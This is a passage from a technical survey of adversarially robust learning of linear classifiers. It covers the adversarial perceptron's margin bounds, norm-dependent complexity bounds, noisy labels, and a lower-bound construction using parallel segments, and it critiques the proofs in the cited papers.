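The proof follows the classical analysis of the perceptron, which Novikoff published in 1962, with attacked points in place of the original ones. Let $u$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the best boundary, and let $R$ be the largest Euclidean length of any point in the two robust neighbourhoods. Every point $z$ that an attacker can produce from an example with label $y$ then satisfies

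$$y\langle u, z\rangle \ge \gamma_r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|z\|_2 \le R.$$

Write $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ updates. Each update adds some $yz$ of this kind, so it increases the component of $w$ along $u$ by at least the robust margin:

$$\langle u, w_t\rangle = \langle u, w_{t-1}\rangle + y\langle u, z\rangle \ge \langle u, w_{t-1}\rangle + \gamma_r.$$

Since $w_0 = 0$, it follows that $\langle u, w_t\rangle \ge t\gamma_r$.

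Meanwhile the length of $w$ grows slowly. Expanding the square gives

$$\|w_t\|_2^2 = \|w_{t-1}\|_2^2 + 2y\langle w_{t-1}, z\rangle + \|z\|_2^2 \le \|w_{t-1}\|_2^2 + R^2.$$

The middle term is at most zero because the algorithm updates only when the attack succeeds. Hence $\|w_t\|_2 \le R\sqrt t$. A vector's component along a unit vector cannot exceed its length, so

$$t\gamma_r \le \langle u, w_t\rangle \le \|w_t\|_2 \le R\sqrt t, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma_r^2}.$$

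This limit holds for any number of examples in any order. In the two-point example, $u = (1, 0)$ and $\gamma_r = 0.2$, and the first weight rises by exactly 0.2 with each update after the first. The limit is very loose there, since it allows 2,677 updates and the algorithm made four.

The argument gives the same limit for any $z$ in the ball that the current classifier misclassifies, even if $z$ is not the attacker's best move. But deciding when the algorithm can safely skip an update does require the best move, because a weaker attack could miss a vulnerable example.

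### From updates to expected robust loss

A limit on updates during training does not directly bound the error on new examples, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a method from Freund and Schapire's 1999 analysis of the perceptron. They draw a number $k$ uniformly from $0, 1, \dots, n$, train on only the first $k$ examples and output the resulting classifier.

Consider the classifier after $t$ examples. Its robust loss is the probability that an attacker can make it misclassify a fresh example. Example $t+1$ is just such a fresh example, and the algorithm updates on it whenever the attack succeeds. The expected robust loss after $t$ examples is therefore at most the probability of an update on example $t+1$. Adding up these probabilities for $t = 0, \dots, n$ gives the expected number of updates on $n+1$ examples, which is at most $R^2/\gamma_r^2$. The random choice of $k$ averages over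 the $n+1$ possible stopping points, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_r] \le \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{R^2}{\gamma_r^2}.$$

This bound has the same form as the classical SVM bound, with robust loss in place of standard loss and the robust margin in place of the ordinary margin.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues state their theorem for the version that trains on all $n$ examples, but their proof covers only the version that stops at random. The proof limits how many updates occur but not when they occur, so it does not rule out a late update that makes a good classifier worse just before the sample runs out.

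For the two square clouds, the bound is $25/(n+1)$ against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $r = 0.5$. Guaranteeing an expected robust loss of 4% takes 624 examples, whereas 99 guarantee an expected standard loss of 4% with the SVM. At $r = 0.9$, the same robust guarantee takes 21,024 examples. At $r = 1$, the robust margin is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with the lower bound of order $d/n$ that Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove for some distributions of this kind.

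### Boundaries that miss the origin

Most data require a classifier with a threshold. The standard way to include one is to add a coordinate with the same value for every input, so that its weight acts as the threshold. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first subtract one training point $x_1$ from all the others, then append the Euclidean diameter $\Delta$ of the sample as the extra coordinate. The attacker is not allowed to change this coordinate.

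If the robust boundary after the shift has unit weight vector $w$ and threshold $b$, the longer vector $(w, -b/\Delta)$ gives the same scores with no threshold:

$$\big\langle (w, -b/\Delta),\ (x - x_1, \Delta)\big\rangle = \langle w, x - x_1\rangle - b.$$

When the sample contains both labels, $|b|$ is at most $\Delta$, so the longer vector has length at most $\sqrt 2$. Rescaling it to length 1 reduces the robust margin by a factor of at most $\sqrt 2$. With their extra coordinate, the attacked inputs have length at most $\sqrt 2$ times the diameter of the robust neighbourhoods. The limit on the number of updates therefore becomes $4\rho_r^2$, which is why the robust aspect ratio appears in the general theorem.

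The published proof computes $\Delta$ from the whole sample but does not address the possibility that a fresh example lies outside that range. Because of this possibility, the training examples and the fresh one are no longer interchangeable. If an upper limit on the diameter is known in advance, the learner can append that limit instead of $\Delta$. The random-stopping argument then works, with the limit replacing the diameter in the bound.

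### The kernel version

A kernel $K(x, x')$ returns the inner product of two inputs after a transformation $\phi$, without computing $\phi$. The adversarial kernel perceptron stores a list of attacked points $z_j$ with their labels $y_j$ and classifies $x$ by the sign of $\sum_j y_j K(z_j, x)$. For each new example $x$, it searches the ball around $x$ for the point where the current classifier does worst, and adds this point to the list if the attack succeeds.

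In the transformed space, this is the adversarial perceptron. The proof doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so it still holds, and the expected robust loss is of order $(R_K/\gamma_r^K)^2/n$, where $R_K$ is the largest length of a transformed attacked point and $\gamma_r^K$ is the robust margin in the transformed space. (One theorem in the appendix by Bhattacharjee and colleagues prints the inverse of this ratio.) For the XOR pattern, which no line can separate, the feature $x_1x_2$ with $r = 0.5$ gives $R_K = 2.25$ and $\gamma_r^K = 0.25$, so the random-stopping version has an expected robust loss of at most $81/(n+1)$.

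The kernel's robust margin is hard to relate to distances between the original inputs. With the popular Gaussian kernel, $K(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|_2^2/2\sigma^2)$, every transformed point has length 1, and two transformed points are never more than $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart. With $\sigma = 1$, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $r = 0.1$ can move a transformed point by at most 0.14 if the inputs have two coordinates, but by almost 1.41 if they have 3,072, which is about the distance between two unrelated images. A larger $\sigma$ reduces this movement but also brings the transformed classes closer together. The same data can thus have a large, small or nonexistent robust margin depending on $\sigma$.

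The attack is also harder to compute for a general kernel. For linear classifiers, the dual norm gives the worst point exactly, but for a general kernel the search inside the ball may not be convex. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest standard optimisation methods, which may find only a local minimum. The algorithm could then skip updates that the guarantee requires.

### When the bound is independent of dimension

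Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their bound as independent of the data's dimension. This is right for Euclidean attacks, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker turns each point into a cube of diameter $2r\sqrt d$. Therefore

$$\frac{\rho_r^2}{n} \ \ge\ \frac{(2r\sqrt d)^2}{\gamma_r^2\, n} \ =\ \frac{4r^2}{\gamma_r^2}\cdot\frac dn.$$

The natural baseline is $d/n$, the rate available without any margin. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, which gives a loss of order $d/n$ for linear classifiers. Ignoring constant factors, the margin bound can improve on this rate only if $\gamma_r > 2r$. Since the robust margin is at most $\gamma - r$, the ordinary margin must exceed $3r$.

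The exact threshold depends on constants. In the version with $R$ instead of the diameter, the same argument uses a corner of the cube that lies at least $r\sqrt d$ from the origin, and the robust margin only has to exceed $r$. In either version the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the spread of the data adds to the diameter.

A guarantee can also be better than $d/n$ and still depend on $d$. With 3,072 coordinates and a robust margin of $10r$, the squared robust aspect ratio is at least 123. This lower bound is 25 times smaller than $d$, but it still doubles when $d$ does. To remove the dependence on $d$, the robust margin has to grow in proportion to $r\sqrt d$, as it does when the evidence about the label is spread over many coordinates.

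### Bounds with other norms

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) had earlier found the same factor by studying the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best classifier in a class can match random labels on a given sample. When it is low, every classifier in the class has a training loss close to its loss on new data.

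The paper considers weight vectors with $\|w\|_s \le W$ for some norm $\ell_s$. It shows that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker raises the complexity by at most

$$\frac{rW\,d^{\,1-1/s}}{\sqrt n},$$

and that the resulting upper bound is correct up to a constant factor. The extra term comes from the dual-norm formula. The attacker lowers every example's score by $r\|w\|_1$. Among weight vectors of Euclidean length $W$, this $\ell_1$ norm can be as large as $W\sqrt d$, and the average of $n$ random signs has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$.

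If each attacked example must have a score of at least 1, the shortest suitable weight vector has Euclidean length $1/\gamma_r$. Setting $W$ to this value makes the extra term in the complexity bound $r\sqrt d/(\gamma_r\sqrt n)$. Its square, $r^2d/(\gamma_r^2n)$, is the contribution of the attacker's cube to the perceptron bound, up to a constant. Unlike the perceptron bound, the complexity bound also covers data that no classifier separates perfectly, but it improves only as $1/\sqrt n$.

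If the learner limits the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights instead ($s = 1$), the factor $d^{1-1/s}$ equals 1 and the extra term no longer depends on the dimension. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended this analysis to every $\ell_p$ attack. The extra term contains the factor

$$\max\big(d^{\,1/q-1/s},\ 1\big),$$

where $\ell_q$ is the dual of the attack norm. A learner avoids the dimension penalty exactly when $s \le q$. Euclidean attacks with a Euclidean limit on the weights meet this condition, as the perceptron bound would suggest.

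This does not make the $\ell_1$ norm the best choice for every $\ell_\infty$ attack, because the limit $W$ must be large enough to admit a good classifier, and its size depends on the norm. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out this trade-off for classifiers that maximise the robust margin. They distinguish dense vectors, in which most entries have size about 1, from $k$-sparse ones, in which only about $k$ entries do. The main terms of their bounds on robust loss against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, all divided by $\sqrt n$, are:

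| Ideal weights | Inputs | Margin measured with $\ell_1$ weights | Margin measured with $\ell_2$ weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\log d} + rd$ | $d + rd$ |
| $k$-sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\log d} + rk$ | $\sqrt{kd} + r\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | $k$-sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d} + rd$ | $\sqrt{kd} + rd$ |
| $k$-sparse | $k$-sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d} + rk$ | $k + r\sqrt{kd}$ |

The last row shows the effect of the attacker alone. The two bounds are nearly equal without an attacker, but an attacker adds a term to the $\ell_2$ bound that grows with $\sqrt d$. For $k = 10$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this term is about $175r$, compared with $10r$ for the $\ell_1$ bound. When the ideal weights are dense and the inputs sparse, the $\ell_2$ bound is better, with or without an attacker.

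Tsilivis and colleagues observed a similar pattern in simulations with linear models on Gaussian data. Gradient descent, which favours weights with a small $\ell_2$ norm, and coordinate descent, which favours a small $\ell_1$ norm, generalised about equally well without perturbations. Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, gradient descent had the larger gap between training and test accuracy. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derived exact formulas for the high-dimensional limit and confirmed that, when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as perturbations grow.

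One can also measure the margin in the attacker's norm. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, point out that a linear classifier withstands an $\ell_p$ attack of radius $r$ on an example exactly when the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary and more than $r$ away from it in $\ell_p$ distance, apart from ties. Robust learning of linear classifiers is therefore ordinary large-margin learning with the margin measured in the $\ell_p$ norm.

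They use an existing online algorithm for this problem, one that processes examples one by one as the perceptron does. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest $\ell_\infty$ radius at which a boundary through the origin can still be perfectly robust, and suppose that no coordinate of any input exceeds 1 in size. The algorithm then fails to be robust at radius $r$ on at most $O(\log d/(r_{\max}-r)^2)$ examples. Combining this with random stopping gives

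$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_r] \le O\!\left(\frac{\log d}{(r_{\max}-r)^2\,n}\right).$$

This can be a large improvement. Suppose each input has $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates. The first is 2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones, and each of the others is $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. Without an attacker, the squared aspect ratio is 5. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $r = 1$, the squared robust aspect ratio is about 12,800, so the adversarial perceptron's guarantee is worse than $d/n$. After we halve all distances to fit the unit range, $r_{\max} = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, and the new bound is of order $4\log d/n$, or about $32/n$.

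On this distribution, another algorithm needs far fewer examples than the robust aspect ratio suggests, so the ratio does not characterise the sample complexity of robust learning, contrary to what Bhattacharjee and colleagues write. The ratio gives an upper limit on the number of examples the adversarial perceptron needs, and for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on sparse signals that limit can be hundreds of times too high. The logarithmic bound is not always better. In the earlier example where the classes differ equally in every coordinate, the squared robust aspect ratio stays at 36 in any dimension, while $4\log d$ grows with $d$.

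### How many training steps are needed

Two years before Bhattacharjee and colleagues published their algorithm, Charles and colleagues had analysed its Euclidean case under the name $\alpha$-perceptron, where $\alpha$ is the attack radius. For training data of length at most 1 with margin $\gamma > \alpha$, they prove that it makes at most

$$\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)^2$$

updates. This is $R^2/\gamma_r^2$ again, because a Euclidean attack increases the largest length from 1 to at most $1+\alpha$ and reduces the margin to $\gamma - \alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit rises from 4 updates at $\alpha = 0$ to 25 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 196 at $\alpha = 0.4$.

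Charles and colleagues used the limit to bound the computation needed to fit a given sample robustly, whereas the random-stopping argument bounds the number of examples needed to do well on new data. Their algorithm keeps drawing from a fixed training set until it makes no more updates, at which point the boundary is at least $\alpha$ from every training example.

Their main results concern logistic regression, which replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing correction with a smooth loss. Gradient descent on attacked examples reaches margin $\alpha$ in a number of steps polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\alpha)$. Ordinary gradient descent also eventually finds the maximum-margin boundary, but it can take exponentially long. In their example, the training set is the single positive point $(1, 0)$ and the initial weights are $(0, c)$. Only the first weight grows, and it grows as the logarithm of the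 number of steps, so the number of steps it needs to exceed $c$ is exponential in $c$.

The fast progress comes from combining the attack with gradient steps, and attacked examples alone do not guarantee it. Suppose each round adds new attacked points to the training set and then picks an arbitrary line that separates all the points so far. Charles and colleagues construct a sequence of such choices, starting from only two training points, in which the margin stays below a fixed small value for a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

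The experiments used points from two discs in the plane and two species from the Iris flower dataset, with attack radii of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On both datasets, training on attacked examples quickly brought the margin up to the attack radius, and the margin then grew more slowly. Ordinary gradient descent generally took much longer to reach the same margin.

### Noisy labels

All the guarantees for the adversarial perceptron require a linear boundary that separates every attacked example. One mislabelled point in the middle of the wrong class is enough to remove the robust margin. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, relax this requirement. They let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the lowest robust loss of any linear classifier through the origin, and assume that the best classifier's boundary is at least $\gamma_0$ from every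 input, including the ones it labels incorrectly.

For an attack radius $r < \gamma_0$, with both measured in the attacker's norm and inputs of length at most 1, gradient descent on attacked examples finds a classifier with robust loss of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{\gamma_0 - r},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The excess of the margin over the attack radius again determines the guarantee. With $\gamma_0 = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, the learned classifier's robust loss may be ten times the optimum or more, which is useful if 0.1% of labels are wrong and nearly empty if 10% are. The stated sample size grows as $1/\mathrm{OPT}^2$ and does not contain $d$. However, the theorem from which Zou and colleagues derive it has coefficients that grow with $d$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the sample size is clearly free of dimension only for Euclidean ones.

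They also prove guarantees without the gap, assuming only that the inputs are spread out reasonably evenly, as a standard Gaussian is. Adversarial training with the usual loss then reaches a robust loss of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ for Euclidean attacks. A nonconvex loss, which limits the influence of badly misclassified examples, improves this to order $\mathrm{OPT}$ if the attack radius and the best classifier's standard loss are small enough. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the corresponding guarantee is worse by a factor of up to $d^{1/4}$ and requires an attack radius of order $d^{-3/4}$ or less.

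Diakonikolas and colleagues get closer to the optimum without assumptions about the distribution, but their learner needs much more computation. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, its robust loss at the slightly smaller radius $(1-\nu)\gamma$ is at most $1+\delta$ times the best robust loss at radius $\gamma$, plus an error $\varepsilon$. It needs order $\log d/(\varepsilon\nu\gamma)^2$ examples. The algorithm repeatedly gives an online learner a random example on which the current weights fail. A run works if it never chooses a mislabelled example, but most runs do choose one, so the algorithm has to try many times. For fixed $\delta$ and $\nu$ the running time grows as $d^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$, so a small margin makes the computation slow even when the number of examples is modest. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability problems, no algorithm that outputs a linear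 classifier can be much faster in general.

More recent work has replaced the margin with assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, consider noisy labels and inputs from a family of smooth, single-peaked distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. Such data have no gap between the classes, so some inputs always lie within the attacker's reach of any useful boundary. For a linear classifier, the fraction of such inputs is proportional to $r$. Their algorithm learns a classifier that keeps this fraction to order $r + \varepsilon$ and predicts almost as accurately as the best linear classifier. The learned classifier need not be linear, and the algorithm needs about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

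## Lower bounds when the robust margin is zero

The guarantee of order $\rho_r^2/n$ gives no bound when the robust margin is zero, although a robust linear classifier may still exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the problem is not specific to the adversarial perceptron. On some distributions that are only just linearly $r$-separable, the expected robust loss is at least of order $d/n$, while the SVM's expected standard loss is at most of order $1/n$.

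The distributions in this result are easy to learn accurately but hard to learn robustly. Without the first property, a lower bound of order $d/n$ on robust loss would add little, because robust loss is never below standard loss and the worst distributions already require order $d/\varepsilon$ examples for accuracy. Earlier lower bounds used overlapping Gaussian classes, where the best robust classifier makes more errors than the best accurate one. Here some linear classifier has zero standard loss and zero robust loss, so the gap between the two losses comes entirely from the difficulty of finding that classifier.

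### Many accurate boundaries, one robust boundary

A zero robust margin does not by itself make learning hard. For the two square clouds with an $\ell_\infty$ attacker and $r = 1$, every line through the origin with negative slope is robust, so the learner still has many to choose from.

Suppose instead that the data lie on two parallel segments in the plane. The lower part of each segment is negative, the upper part is positive, and an empty gap separates them. Any line that crosses both gaps classifies every point correctly. Let the attack radius be half the length of a gap. The attacker can then move the points on either side of a gap almost to its centre, so the only line that can be robust is the one through both centres.

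To find the centre of a gap, the learner has to locate both ends, which requires examples close to them. Examples further away are enough to find an accurate line, but they barely narrow down where the robust line lies.

Without an attacker, the learner only has to place a cut-off somewhere inside the wide gap between two classes. The attacker in effect closes that gap, so the learner has to find the exact point where the classes meet, and its error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of examples on that segment. In $d$ dimensions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use $d$ segments, which have to share the $n$ examples.

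### The segments in $d$ dimensions

Let $e_i$ be the unit vector along the $i$th coordinate axis. Segment $i$ starts at $v_i = Re_i$ and ends at $v_i + u$, where

$$u = \frac{R}{\sqrt d}\,(1, 1, \dots, 1).$$

All the segments are parallel and have Euclidean length $R$. Segment $i$ consists of the points $v_i + su$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. Its gap is centred at $s = a_i$ and extends $\lambda$ on either side. Points with $s < a_i - \lambda$ are negative and points with $s > a_i + \lambda$ are positive. The examples are uniformly distributed over the parts of the segments outside the gaps.

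Exactly one hyperplane passes through all $d$ gap centres. Bhattacharjee and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the ends of the gaps are at distance $r$ from this hyperplane in the attacker's norm. They choose $R$ in proportion to $r$ so that $\lambda$ is about $2/9$, and each gap therefore takes up about $4/9$ of its segment.

The numbers are simplest for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $r = 1$, for which $R = 4.5\sqrt d$. Every coordinate increases by 4.5 from one end of a segment to the other, and the gap takes up 2 of those 4.5 units. The attacker can raise or lower every coordinate by 1 at once, which is just enough to reach the centre of the gap from either edge.

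The centres may vary slightly from segment to segment. If one lies more than $1/\sqrt d$ above the average, the hyperplane has a negative weight. The attacker can then do more damage by moving the coordinate with that weight in the opposite direction to the others, and a gap of this length is no longer wide enough.

For other attack norms, the gap length that makes the hyperplane exactly robust depends slightly on the positions of all the centres. To keep it constant, Bhattacharjee and colleagues arrange the segments in groups of three. In each group, they draw a random number $t$, raise one centre by $t$, and lower the other two by a total of $t$, split so that $\lambda$ does not change. The resulting distribution has $d/3$ independent unknowns.

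### Why accuracy stays easy

Adding segments does not make the data more spread out relative to the margin. The points furthest apart are the start of one segment and the end of another, at distance $\sqrt3\,R$ in any dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the ordinary margin is at least $R/18$, so the aspect ratio is at most $18\sqrt3 \approx 31$. This estimate is loose; if every gap is in the middle of its segment, the margin is $2R/9$ and the aspect ratio is about 7.8.

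The ratio does not depend on $d$, so the classical bound gives the SVM an expected standard loss of order $1/n$. A learner that knew how the data were constructed would need no examples to classify accurately, because the centres stay so close to the middle of their segments that the hyperplane through the $d$ midpoints passes through every gap, whichever distribution from the family generated the data.

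### From uncertain positions to a lower bound

For any single distribution, some learner ignores its training data and always outputs the right hyperplane. A lower bound for all learners therefore has to involve many distributions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues draw the distribution $\mathcal D$ at random, by drawing the gap positions, and then draw the training sample $S$ from $\mathcal D$. If a learner's robust loss averages at least $cd/n$ over both draws, then its expected robust loss is at least $cd/n$ on some distribution. That distribution may depend on the learner and on $n$.

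The average can also be taken in the opposite order:

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\,\mathbb E_{S}\big[\mathcal L_r(A_S, \mathcal D)\big] = \mathbb E_{S}\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D \mid S}\big[\mathcal L_r(A_S, \mathcal D)\big].$$

The sample is fixed on the right-hand side, so $A_S$ is a single classifier, however complicated the algorithm. It remains to show that no single classifier does well on average over the distributions that could have produced the sample.

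For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a simplified version of the argument gives an explicit constant. The groups of three are unnecessary here, because $\lambda$ is always 2/9 as long as the centres stay within the permitted range. We can draw each centre independently and uniformly from positions within $1/(2\sqrt d)$ of the segment's midpoint. For large $n$, the calculation has four steps:

1. Each segment receives about $n/d$ examples, spread over five ninths of its length. The nearest negative example is therefore about $5d/(9n)$ from the gap on average, and so is the nearest positive one.
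2. The learner may know $\lambda$, but the gap could still be anywhere between these two examples. This leaves an interval of average length $10d/(9n)$ for its centre. All positions in the interval are equally likely, because every distribution in the family spreads its probability over the same total length.
3. Suppose the classifier switches from negative to positive at position $b$ while the true centre is at $a > b$. The attacker can move every negative point between $b - \lambda$ and $a - \lambda$ to a place that the classifier labels positive. If $a < b$, the same happens to positive points. Either way, the attack succeeds on a stretch of length $|a - b|$. The best choice of $b$ is the middle of the interval, where the average error is a quarter of the interval's length, or $5d/(18n)$.
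4. The data occupy five ninths of each segment, so dividing by 5/9 turns this length into a probability.

The result is

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L_r] \gtrsim \frac{d}{2n}.$$

With 3,072 coordinates and ten million examples, the expected robust loss is at least about 0.015%, which is 3,072 times the bound that the same formula gives for $d = 1$.

The proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues covers every $\ell_p$ attack with $p > 1$ and follows the same plan, with an extra difficulty in the third step. Suppose a linear classifier crosses the segments at positions $b_1, \dots, b_d$ instead of $a_1, \dots, a_d$. Around each crossing is a zone in which points are not robust. The width of this zone depends on the tilt of the hyperplane, so a wrong hyperplane might have narrower zones and recover some of its losses. They show that this can offset at most half the damage, which leaves

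$$\mathcal L_r \ge \frac{1}{2d}\sum_{i=1}^d |a_i - b_i|.$$

Zero robust loss therefore requires every crossing to be exactly right.

### Limits of the proof

The theorem is stated for every learning algorithm, but the proof in the appendix covers only algorithms that output a linear classifier. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks this restriction is unnecessary, because the third step above works for a boundary of any shape if we define $b$ as the first position in the interval that the classifier labels positive.

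Under Euclidean attacks, however, half a gap is slightly longer than $r$ unless all the centres are at the same position. This slack lets a curved boundary cross each segment at any point within a short distance of the centre, and it can cross each one independently because neighbouring segments are about $6.4r$ apart. Once the sample locates every centre to within that distance, a learner with a curved boundary can reach zero robust loss on that distribution. The proof therefore doesn't establish the lower bound for improper learners under Euclidean attacks.

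The theorem is also stated for every $n$, but the bound cannot hold when $n < cd$, because $cd/n$ then exceeds 1 and the loss is a probability. The appendix assumes that $n$ is "sufficiently large" but gives no threshold.

The number of examples at which the lower bound can apply depends on how far the gap centres may move from the midpoints of their segments. Let $\Delta$ be the largest such distance. A lemma in the appendix requires $\Delta$ to be at most about $d^{-3}$. The hyperplane through the midpoints then has a robust loss of at most about $1.8\Delta$, and a learner can output it without looking at any data. The lower bound of order $d/n$ can therefore hold only when $d/n$ is at most of order $d^{-3}$, which requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^4$. With 3,072 coordinates, $d^4$ is about 90 trillion.

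Bhattacharjee and colleagues also state the result as a sample complexity of order $d/\varepsilon$ for every target loss $\varepsilon$, but their proof supports this only for targets of order $d^{-3}$ or less. The simplified version for $\ell_\infty$ attacks is much less restrictive, because the centres can vary over a range of width $1/\sqrt d$. It applies once $n$ is of order $d^{3/2}$, which is about 170,000 in 3,072 dimensions. At that $n$, the robust loss is still close to 1%.

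There is a smaller discrepancy in the aspect ratio. The theorem states that hard distributions exist for any limit on the ratio above 20, but the appendix proves only that the ratio is at most 31, and the last step of the proof requires a limit above 10. The error is harmless because the true ratio is close to 7.8 when $\Delta$ is as small as the proof requires, so a limit above 20 is more than sufficient.

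The lower bound also does not extend to kernel classifiers, a case that Bhattacharjee and colleagues leave open.

### Between zero and a large robust margin

The worst-case rate of order $d/n$ from *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* needs no room between the robust neighbourhoods, so it also holds at zero robust margin, as long as some linear classifier is perfectly robust. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reaches the same rate with a majority vote over robustly trained classifiers. Combining this rate with the large-margin guarantee gives

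$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L_r] \le O\!\left(\frac{\min\{d,\ \rho_r^2\}}{n}\right).$$

A learner that doesn't know which term is smaller can train both kinds of classifier on half of the examples and keep the one with fewer robust errors on the other half. This increases the bound by a constant factor.

For example, take data with 3,072 coordinates, diameter 10 and margin 1, and a Euclidean attacker:

| Attack radius $r$ | Robust margin | $\rho_r^2$ (at most) | $\min\{d, \rho_r^2\}$ (at most) |
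|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 484 | 484 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2,116 | 2,116 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 13,924 | 3,072 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.4 million | 3,072 |
| 1 | 0 | – | 3,072 |

Ignoring constant factors, the margin gives a better bound than the dimension until the attack radius reaches about 79% of the margin. Beyond that point, the dimension gives the better bound, and a stronger attacker does not raise it as long as some linear classifier remains robust.

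The number of examples needed in the middle of this range is less clear. Lower bounds for ordinary large-margin learning also apply to robust loss. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) studies linear classifiers that give no label to points too close to their boundary, and uses the perceptron's mistake bound to upper-bound the VC dimension of this class. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) states the general rule that the VC dimension governs how many examples such a class needs. But these results depend on the ordinary margin. In the example above, they give a lower bound of at most order $100/n$ at every attack radius, so they cannot show that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

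Research on tolerant robust learning is closer to the case of a small robust margin. As *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) explains, this setting compares the learner's loss under one set of perturbations with the best classifier's loss under a larger set. If the larger set is a ball of radius $(1+\alpha)r$ and some linear classifier is perfectly robust against it, then the robust margin at radius $r$ is at least $\alpha r$ for Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

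Most results in this area are upper bounds. Before 2026, the best upper bound for balls grew with the number of coordinates multiplied by $\log(1 + 1/\alpha)$, which suggested that learning with a small tolerance might require many more examples. Montasser removed this term, so in the worst case the rate is of order $d/n$ with or without tolerance.

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) prove a lower bound for linear classifiers in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*. They show that for some choices of perturbation sets, a proper learner can have a robust loss above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, however many examples it receives. Those sets are scattered pieces of a sphere, designed so that every permitted hyperplane fails on many of them, and are very different from balls of a fixed radius. For such balls, they cite an earlier result that minimising the robust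 training loss needs only about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, the same as in ordinary learning with noisy labels.

There appears to be no published lower bound that separates robust from standard loss at small positive robust margins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state that their bound concerns distributions with $\gamma_r = 0$. Their segments do lead to a partial answer for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

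If the attack radius is reduced from $r$ to $0.99999r$ on the same data in 3,072 dimensions, the robust margin becomes positive, with a robust aspect ratio of about 900,000. A learner can then miss the centre of each gap by about 0.000002 of the segment's length without any loss. With ten million examples, the typical error is nearly 40 times that distance, so the lower bound falls by less than 3%. With ten billion examples, the typical error is far smaller than that distance, and the robust loss practically disappears.

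A lower bound may use a different distribution for each $n$, though. When $n$ is above ten million, we can move most of the probability to a single point, such as the start of the first segment, so that only about ten million of the examples carry information about the gaps. The margins do not change, because they depend on where examples can occur, not on how often. The expected robust loss is then still at least about $1{,}500/n$, which is close to $d/(2n)$.

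The same argument works for $\ell_\infty$ attacks when the robust aspect ratio is well above $\sqrt d$ and $n$ is at least of order $d^{3/2}$. In this range, a small positive robust margin is no better in the worst case than a zero margin, and the upper bound of order $d/n$ is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The argument does not apply to data whose squared robust aspect ratio is below $d$. For Euclidean attacks, much of the table above falls in this range. At $r = 0.75$, the upper bound is of order $2{,}116/n$, and the lower bound carried over from ordinary learning is at most of order $100/n$. It is an open question whether robust learning needs more examples than accurate learning at such margins.

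## Worst-case theory over all distributions

The large-margin guarantees help only if the data have a large margin, and a learner often cannot tell in advance whether they do. In distribution-free theory, researchers fix a class of classifiers and look for a number of examples that suffices for every distribution. If some classifier in the class is perfect, this number is of order $v/\varepsilon$ for standard loss, where $v$ is the VC dimension of the class and $\varepsilon$ is the target loss. Two papers from 2026 prove that the same number suffices for robust loss, whatever set of perturbations the attacker can use.

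### Linear classifiers keep their VC dimension

For linear classifiers, most of the answer comes from *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018). The paper treats a classifier under attack as having three possible outputs. The output is +1 or −1 if the classifier gives that label to the whole ball around the input, and "always wrong" if the ball contains both labels, because the attacker can then pick whichever is incorrect. The paper defines the adversarial VC dimension as the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which these attacked classifiers can produce every pattern of errors.

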